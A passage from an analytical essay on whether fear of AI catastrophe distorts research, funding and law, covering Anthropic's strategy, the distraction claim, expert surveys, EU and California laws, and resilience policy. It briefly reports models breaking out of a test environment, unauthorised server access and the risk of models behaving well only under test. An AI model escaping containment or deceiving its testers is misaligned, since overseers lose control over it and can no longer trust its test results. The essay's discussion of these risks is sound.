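Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's strategy in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would raise standards across the industry by building AI responsibly, but only if its own models were among the most advanced. The strategy relies on influencing rivals and the law as well as on technical work.

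Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. For example, the company had its Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, after strengthening their safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners that protect computer systems. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of the delay. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

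The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some advantage for safety and is not interested only in winning. It also shows how little time a lead may provide. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic released on 18 November. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signers by 24 November.

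Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accused Anthropic of presenting AI's self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, of dropping in February its commitments to pause unilaterally, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei's defence predates the statement, so it is not a reply to these charges.

The dropped commitments point to a competitive pressure that a careful company cannot escape by improving its engineering. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals without making the world much safer. But if each company loosens its commitments for this reason, development speeds up and puts more pressure on the others to do the same. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes this vicious cycle. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September,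 believes Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

The statement's signers, who disagree about a great deal, include Casper, Pinker, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Their variety suggests that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one faction, but it does not show that the charges are true. The statement also does not compare Anthropic's safety record with those of its rivals, which we would need to decide whether the world would be safer without Anthropic.

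### Pessimists who want a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic groups, is a clear counterexample to the claim that catastrophists generally trust technical fixes. It worked for years on the technical problem of alignment, but has since turned to governance and now favours halting the development of superintelligence by international agreement. Its president, Soares, signed the statement against Anthropic.

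People who are confident that engineers will solve alignment have less reason to expect a catastrophe, so those who give the highest estimates of its probability have often lost faith in a technical solution. The charge of relying on a technical fix applies better to people who want to build AI first because they fear it, and who think they can make it safe.

Some philosophers who want a ban move even further from technical fixes by treating AI as a political problem. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that rapid job losses could lead labour movements around the world to demand an end to research on the most advanced AI. They admit that their plan is ethically dubious, since it might mean letting automation hurt workers in order to provoke them.

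Landau-Taylor objects to slowing AI down by political means as well. He argues that American institutions are declining, so a delay could leave a less competent government in charge when superintelligence arrives. He also expects a government convinced of AI's importance to develop it for military purposes. One reader replies that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and slower development would give people more time to learn from them. A delay would also give alignment researchers more time, and their results could accumulate even while governments got worse.

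That last defence of a delay still relies on a technical solution, and so does Yudkowsky's plan. As Landau-Taylor describes it, Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to last until biotechnology can produce people intelligent enough to build superintelligence without a fatal mistake. Landau-Taylor thinks the halt would have to last at least fifty years, even on very optimistic assumptions, and would require intrusive surveillance of computers everywhere. Weinberg hoped that technology would give society time to change, but Yudkowsky wants a political agreement to hold until the technology is ready.

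## Effects on governance priorities

People who fear an AI catastrophe want public attention, research money and new laws, and some want governments to have much more power over computing. Critics say the fear has already taken attention and money from people whom AI harms today. Events that fit this complaint are easy to find, but it is hard to show that fear of catastrophe caused them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investment in AI, warnings of extinction, concern about bias and plans for regulation all grew at the same time. ChatGPT itself may have caused much of the growth in each.

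### The distraction claim

The distraction claim is that concern about AI catastrophe draws attention, money or legislation away from AI's present harms. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make the strongest case for the claim. They write for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation in Berlin that investigates how automated systems affect people. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on distant dangers and work on present ones could in theory help each other. They argue that a particular way of reasoning about catastrophe prevents this:

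- People who compare risks by expected value multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future lives.
- No present harm, such as discrimination by an algorithm, can outweigh the result.
- People who reason this way control large sums of money and have influence over governments.
- Present harms therefore get less money and attention than they deserve.

The point about expected value is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, but it has little force against people who put the risk at several percent and do not need future generations to make their case. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI safety, still accepts the argument from future generations but no longer likes using it in public. He thinks it can make a danger to people's own families sound remote.

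Müller and Spielkamp cite a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy as an example of influence over governments. Open Philanthropy is a large foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In 2022 it placed a fellow with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the foundation had access, but not that the fellow changed a decision. Of the nine forums the senators held in 2023, one dealt with doom scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

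Müller and Spielkamp also think that a focus on superintelligence suits AI companies, because their profits are safe if it stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule against discriminatory software, by contrast, costs a company money now.

Müller and Spielkamp add that neglecting present harms could itself lead to catastrophe. Violations of human rights can erode democracy, and countries with failing institutions may be unable to cooperate against a common threat. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that longtermists give such chains of events too little weight because the chains are hard to model, but they say this needs more research. If they are right, even someone who cares only about preventing extinction has a reason to protect human rights.

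Lennard also finds it suspicious that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, when opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Her argument could hold even if the executives were sincere, since a sincere warning can also take up time that people would have spent on present harms. But other events explain the timing at least as well. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. The opposition Lennard describes had also grown during three years of public talk about extinction, which is some evidence against the claim that such talk distracts people from present harms.

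Critics who blame talk of extinction for the neglect of present harms must show that the talk had some effect, such as increasing investment in AI, and that this effect drew attention away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts both steps. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people fear a catastrophe. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead. Warnings can also distract if they concern only future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

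### Experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the distraction claim on members of the public between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes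 were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise may be due to chance. A fall would have suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Overall, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

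In the second experiment, however, the headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points, so any distraction the headlines caused was probably slight.

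These experiments cannot show how legislators behave. Participants could rate both kinds of danger ten out of ten, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas a minister may listen to the same advisers for years. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the findings count against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

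### Competition for attention

Häggström points out that the argument that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms assumes that total attention is fixed. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 20 on catastrophe and 80 on present harms. If it doubles the time for catastrophe to 40 hours and the total stays the same, present harms get only 60 hours. But if alarm about catastrophe leads the parliament to spend 150 hours on AI, present harms get 110.

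Häggström cites two early studies of whether warnings about AI catastrophe increase or reduce attention to AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Grunewald (2023) found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the open letter and the extinction statement. Friedrich (2023) found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems. Häggström calls neither study conclusive. GPT-4 came out in the same spring as the letter, and its release could have increased interest in AI ethics by more than the warnings reduced it.

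Häggström thinks the most important issue is whether the danger of AI catastrophe is real. Any attention it gets is wasted if it is what the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker calls a "ghost story", but if it is real, taking some attention from other subjects may be justified, just as a fire alarm justifies interrupting a meeting. Evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts from other subjects would therefore not be enough to decide whether people should talk about it less.

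Changes in research topics have also made a sharp division between present and future harms less plausible. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts papers on AI safety by subject. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Work on defending AI systems, controlling their capabilities and modelling threats rose from 18% to 60%, as researchers turned to chatbots already in use. Within AI ethics, the shares for fairness and privacy stayed steady at about 40% and 22%. These percentages suggest that much of what now counts as safety research concerns existing systems. They cannot show whether safety grew at the expense of ethics, because they describe only the mix of topics within each field.

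### Funding

Fear of catastrophe has most clearly affected charitable giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, supports a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 50%. The foundation says it is moving quickly partly because AI could transform the world within a few years.

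Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the grants that thirteen funders made in 2025 and expect to make in 2026. The figures add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to one another.

The nearest equivalent for AI's wider social effects is much smaller. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a plan by ten American foundations to spend that sum over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports the first grants from the foundations' shared fund, with $10 million of the total set aside for a later call for applications.

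Both amounts are tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion of capital in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $2.3 billion a day, more than the thirteen safety funders expect to give in the whole year. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that the four companies' investment for the year will be nearly triple that of two years earlier.

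| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Capital investment by four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| Expected grants from thirteen AI safety funders, 2026 | about $1.85 billion |
| Humanity AI, average over five years | $100 million |

The table suggests that donors give about 18 times as much to AI safety as to AI's present harms, but the true ratio is probably lower. Universities, trade unions, civil rights groups and public regulators also work on discrimination, privacy and employment, and Humanity AI's budget does not include their spending. The safety total also leaves out most of what companies and governments spend on safety. Some grants fit both categories. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on resilience, for example, includes AI's effects on young people.

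Even an accurate ratio would not show that money moved from one cause to the other. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), nearly all the big safety funders had long supported the field, and AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from donors new to it. The warnings of 2023 therefore do not seem to have drawn many large donors away from other AI causes.

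It is also unclear where the money would otherwise have gone. The Next Web (2026) reports that Coefficient expects to give away a total of about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities. If the foundation stopped worrying about AI, it might well spend the money on malaria rather than biased algorithms. Erik, who wanted to fight malaria in the earlier example, may have a stronger complaint about the foundation's priorities than AlgorithmWatch does.

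The comparison with company investment does not show how much money safety work needs, because making a technology safe can cost far less than building it and some of the companies' investment has nothing to do with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless makes a similar comparison and finds that known funding for work on resilience is small relative to investment in AI. If every safety grant were moved to present harms, work on those harms would still have only about a quarter of a cent for each dollar that the four companies invest.

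### Laws against catastrophe and present harms

Some AI laws are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, while others deal with harms that AI already causes. The table compares five prominent examples from California and the European Union.

| Law | Main concern | Requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
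| California's SB 53 | Catastrophe | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Catastrophe and other large-scale harm | Testing, reduction of risks, security and incident reports | Began to apply in August 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Present harms | Risk management, suitable data and human oversight | Postponed in July 2026 |
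| EU ban on nudification apps | Present harms | No AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent | Began to apply in December 2026 |

California's SB 1047 was meant to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires transparency. It makes large developers explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including any risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

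The EU AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk, and for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, lending, education and policing. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

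The EU's systemic-risk duties, which are aimed at catastrophe, already apply, while its high-risk duties have been postponed, so people who lose a job to a biased algorithm must wait for protection. This timetable does not clearly support the distraction claim, because the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned nudification apps, which are a present harm. The European Commission justified the delay by citing unfinished technical standards and the burden on businesses. The high-risk duties also affect many companies across the economy, while the systemic-risk duties affect a small number of AI developers, so more companies had a reason to ask for a delay to the high-risk duties.

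California's record fits the claim even less well, because its legislators evidently had time for bills on catastrophic risk as well as other AI bills. Newsom vetoed the stricter of the two catastrophe bills, but in the month before that he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes.

Five laws from two places are weak evidence for or against the claim that warnings of extinction draw legislators' attention away from present harms. The laws differ in scope and strictness, and no one knows what legislators would have passed without those warnings. Stronger evidence would come from committee timetables, interviews with officials, or a bill on present harms that failed because its supporters had shifted their attention to catastrophic risks.

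### The Stories We Govern By

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined how competing accounts of AI's future could limit the policies that governments consider. They analysed one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* for people who fear extinction, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for those who want faster development, and a statement of research principles from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of present harms. They compared the texts' visions of the future, social values, views of science, and assumptions about how much control people have over events.

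One analysis concludes that texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. MIRI expects disaster without an international "off switch", Andreessen expects stagnation without free markets, and DAIR expects deeper inequality without resistance from the communities that AI affects.

This meaning of determinism is so broad that it would cover almost any warning that comes with a remedy, including a doctor's advice to stop smoking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns for a halt because its forecast is conditional. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more persuasive when they object that each camp presents its own remedy as the only one.

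They also see traces of these stories in policy. A 2023 US executive order triggered regulation based on how much computation was used to train a model, which they think treats danger as only a matter of scale. A 2025 order from a new administration presents AI as a race for global leadership. The UK's AI Security Institute studies loss of control as well as misuse and bias. They write that criticism of present harms informed the EU's AI Act, which would be surprising if fear of extinction had pushed that criticism aside.

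Oldenburg and Papyshev chose three texts as typical, but these cannot represent everyone in each camp. A resemblance between a text and a law does not show that one influenced the other. They acknowledge that they do not know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

### Expert rankings of AI risks

Whether governments have the wrong priorities depends partly on which risks are greatest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about this, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

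The researchers divided AI's dangers into 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, the experts assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and organisations made no extra effort to reduce them.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
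|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These five risks are varied, but their severity ratings are too close to rank them. The experts gave almost equal ratings to dangerous capabilities, which worry people who fear superintelligence, and concentrated power, which worries people who criticise technology companies. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and deliberate disinformation with 22.1%.

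Saeri and colleagues also asked about a future in which governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. For that future, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 9%, down 8 percentage points. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Three of them are among the social and environmental harms that critics say catastrophists neglect. Many experts seem to think such harms could become catastrophic.

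A 21.5% chance of catastrophe, as Saeri and colleagues defined it, is not comparable with a P(doom) of 21.5%. They counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. The four technology companies invested twice that sum in a single quarter, and losing $100 billion would be far less serious than a million deaths.

Self-selection may also have made the panel more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well particular precautions would work or what they would cost. A government deciding where to spend money would need those answers too, because the most severe risk may not be the cheapest to reduce.

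### Regulatory capture

Rules meant to prevent catastrophe could worsen the concentration of power that concerns the experts. One way this could happen is through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Andreessen alleged regulatory capture in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol in the United States, and some AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from the ban.

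Licensing could favour large companies because many of its costs are fixed. A licence that cost $5 million a year would take half the income of a start-up with $10 million a year, but only 0.01% of the income of a company with $50 billion. Licensing might also prevent developers from publishing models for anyone to copy, which would remove a source of competition.

The behaviour of large AI companies only partly fits the theory that they warn of catastrophe as a scheme to obtain licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 the following year, while Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a model. If licensing had been the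 companies' aim, they would probably have pursued it more consistently.

The wording of the laws also counts against the theory. SB 1047 exempted cheaper models, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Small companies could still suffer if later governments lowered the thresholds.

Large companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety plan, so a company largely sets the standard it must meet. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation instead. The statement against Anthropic accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. On this evidence, strict licensing is a less immediate danger than rules that change little, although strict licensing could follow if a few companies came to dominate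 the industry.

### Emergency powers and the vulnerable world

Governments often take extra powers in an emergency and give them up slowly. Most emergencies end, but the threat of an AI catastrophe might last for as long as people can build powerful AI. A government that treated it as an emergency could therefore claim exceptional powers indefinitely. Critics raised a similar objection when Jonas discussed benign tyranny as a response to ecological crisis.

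Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is hard to answer for anyone who opposes such powers. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and grey ones, whose effects are mixed. A black ball, like Nielsen's "recipe for ruin", would by default destroy civilisation. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they had been easy to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

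His argument for surveillance has four steps:

- Technological progress may eventually give small groups or individuals the means to destroy civilisation.
- Among billions of people, a few would use them.
- Ordinary policing cannot reliably stop people before they act.
- Civilisation would then survive only if governments could detect and prevent almost every attempt.

Ordinary policing might fail to prevent mass destruction even if very few people wanted to cause it. If one person in 10 million did, there would be about 800 of them in the world, and a police force that stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" that might do better, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officials step in when they see something suspicious. He does not claim that the world is vulnerable in this way or recommend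 building the system now, and he acknowledges that a government could badly abuse it.

A "black ball" is Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If one exists and no other defence against it works, his argument for mass surveillance is hard to fault. People who would never accept such surveillance must say either that they would prefer the destruction of civilisation or that the situation will not arise. Most would say it will not arise, and so far they have been right, since nobody has found such a technology.

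Mass surveillance might not be the safer choice even if it made technological destruction less likely. A government that watched everyone could make itself impossible to remove, and a permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. Suppose surveillance reduced the chance of destruction from 10% to 1% but created a 15% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, surveillance would increase the overall danger, though it would reduce it if the chance of tyranny were only 3%. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, so a government that asked for such powers would be guessing about its own future conduct.

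Measures narrower than mass surveillance may also be enough. Governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, which is possible because these materials are rare and hard to produce. Training the most advanced AI models currently takes huge data centres, so inspectors could watch those instead of the whole population. Inspections would become less effective as training became cheaper, and the choice between tolerating the risk and watching everyone would then be harder to avoid. People who dislike surveillance therefore have a reason to support inspections early.

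None of the five laws in the earlier table gives a government power to monitor the public. The fear that warnings about AI will lead to emergency rule is therefore a forecast, and it needs evidence just as a forecast of extinction does. It has more historical precedent, because governments have abused emergency powers many times and no AI system has yet taken over a country.

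## Proposals for correcting the bias

People who think that fear of an AI catastrophe distorts research and policy have proposed several corrections. Some want to change how researchers argue about the danger or who judges it, while others recommend policies that make sense however large the danger is. A bias is a failure to respond to evidence, so a correction that lowered everyone's estimate regardless of the facts would replace one bias with another. The proposals therefore have to work whether or not catastrophe is a real prospect.

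### Plausibility checks

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) offers a checklist for spotting weak arguments about AI catastrophe, based on a review of academic papers. (Some web pages wrongly credit the review to Milton Mueller.) On 27 September 2024, the researchers searched the scholarly indexes Scopus and Web of Science for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". The search returned 233 results, including 45 duplicates. They kept 81 after reading the abstracts and then the papers, and at least two of them read each one.

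The review found many bold claims with little support. Many papers linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, often without explaining how this would happen. Calculated dates and probabilities were very common. One paper speculated that AI agents built on chatbots could cut the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Hardly any discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, ownership and politics. Thorstad's paper was an exception, arguing that diminishing returns to research and the physical limits of chips would hinder runaway growth in intelligence.

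A reader who uses the checklist asks, among other things:

- whether the author infers general intelligence from success in games and benchmarks;
- whether the author treats machines like people, or switches from AI to a vaguely defined "general" AI;
- what would prove that such AI exists and that humanity has lost control of it;
- whether the author treats catastrophe as something people can calculate;
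- whether the argument allows for economic, material and political limits;
- whether the author or the author's employer gains from attention to AI.

The question about limits helps separate strong forecasts from weak ones, since anyone who predicts superintelligence by 2030 should be able to explain where the chips and electricity will come from. Suspicion of calculation is less useful. It would have cast doubt on the 1974 warning about the ozone layer, when chemists had a theory and a calculation but no measured damage. The checklist also covers only alarming claims. A sceptic who says machines will never match people may be relying on an equally vague idea of intelligence, so readers should ask the same questions of sceptical claims.

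The search missed most technical research on AI safety. Researchers in that field often publish at conferences, as preprints or on company websites, and a paper on why a model cheats at its training task may not mention extinction. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two indexes do not contain every scientific view. Their search also predates the security incidents of 2026. Their conclusion that AI catastrophes are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise goes further than their evidence. They showed that many of the 81 papers contain weak arguments, but this does not rule out the dangers those papers describe.

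Bareis and colleagues also want calmer language. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly complains that "broken metaphors" feed both panic about rogue machines and utopian hype. A week before that article, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever won the race for it would win. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Trump later threatened to have the US financial regulator make the name compulsory. Trump used grand language to promote a race, so dramatic words do not always encourage caution. Calmer words would do little harm even if the danger were real, provided that people still described it plainly. For example, a report that a model gained unauthorised access to a company's servers is less dramatic than talk of a rogue mind and more useful to a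 regulator.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, recommend measures that would still help if their own view of AI proved wrong. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Their main recommendation is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They propose four kinds of policy:

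- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building knowledge and skill through research on AI risks, transparency rules and technical experts in government;
- preparing for particular dangers with early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences;
- spreading AI widely through competition and the open release of models.

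Apart from spreading AI widely, they describe all of these as "no regret" policies, which help whatever AI turns out to be. They cautiously recommend wide access for now, though they admit it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Casper, do not think aligned models are enough. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, but an email filter can block fraudulent emails whoever wrote them. Companies that make synthetic DNA can similarly screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not AI helped the customer. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, including licensing, because a society that relied on such restrictions would have little other protection once a model leaked.

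They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison supports researching the risk rather than neglecting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a dangerously literal system would fail long before anyone gave it power. If a robot sent to buy paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Their argument assumes that organisations test a system before trusting it, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Anthropic's incidents count against the first assumption, because a setup mistake gave Claude access to the real internet when nobody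 had decided it was ready. A system might also behave well only during tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and argue that AI can help people detect it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. Its author still thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more important.

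Their emphasis has changed since 2025. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) stresses that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who can use AI without first reorganising a company. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called AI "transformative" and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan regular tests to give early warning of it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents.

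Kapoor and colleagues still expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how fast society changes, and they call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They have thus kept their main recommendation even though their description of the technology has changed considerably, which is some evidence that the recommendation does not depend on one view of AI.

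The main objection to resilience is that it fails against harms that are very fast or irreversible. A city can repair its power grid after a cyberattack and protect it better, but humanity can't recover from extinction, and a pathogen could spread within weeks while a vaccine takes months to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because their idea of resilience includes making harm less likely as well as less severe. A well-protected server would obstruct both a human hacker and an AI system that had escaped control. Such protection might stop a system about as capable as a human expert, but a superintelligence could probably find weaknesses that no defender knew about.

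Resilience also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting access to advanced models delays their spread by a few months at most, and conclude that governments should urgently prepare for everyone to have them. But defenders could make good use of a few months, as Anthropic's partners could with their early access to its Mythos-class models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could also give defenders more time, so mild restrictions and resilience can support each other.

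They also suggest that resilience is neglected because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to cooperate over many years, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. Resilience might therefore be the better policy in theory but still protect people less than restrictions if governments never build it.

### Catastrophe from ordinary harms

Other proposals still treat catastrophe as a risk but change how people imagine it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, unfair automated decisions, loss of privacy and economic instability, weaken society until a shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process with climate change, in which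 each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar idea into three claims:

- AI will cause several different harms.
- Interactions between the harms will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms.
- The total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a cyberattack on a power grid would kill 1,000 people on its own, and false medical rumours on their own would kill 100. If the rumours spread during the blackout and kept people away from the hospitals that still had power, the two together might kill 3,000. The interaction would then account for 1,900 of the deaths.

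Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, just as NASA studies how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. The final claim is the hardest to support. Societies have recovered from overlapping wars, epidemics and depressions, and people often respond to harm by making repairs. After a severe cyberattack, hospitals may replace old software, which leaves them less vulnerable to the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI's social and economic harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

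These models address the complaint that catastrophists neglect present harms, but not that they overestimate the danger. Adding another route to catastrophe can only raise its total probability, and someone inclined to expect disaster could treat every biased algorithm as a step towards collapse. To guard against this, researchers could specify measures of resilience, such as recovery time after cyberattacks, and lower their estimates if those measures improved.

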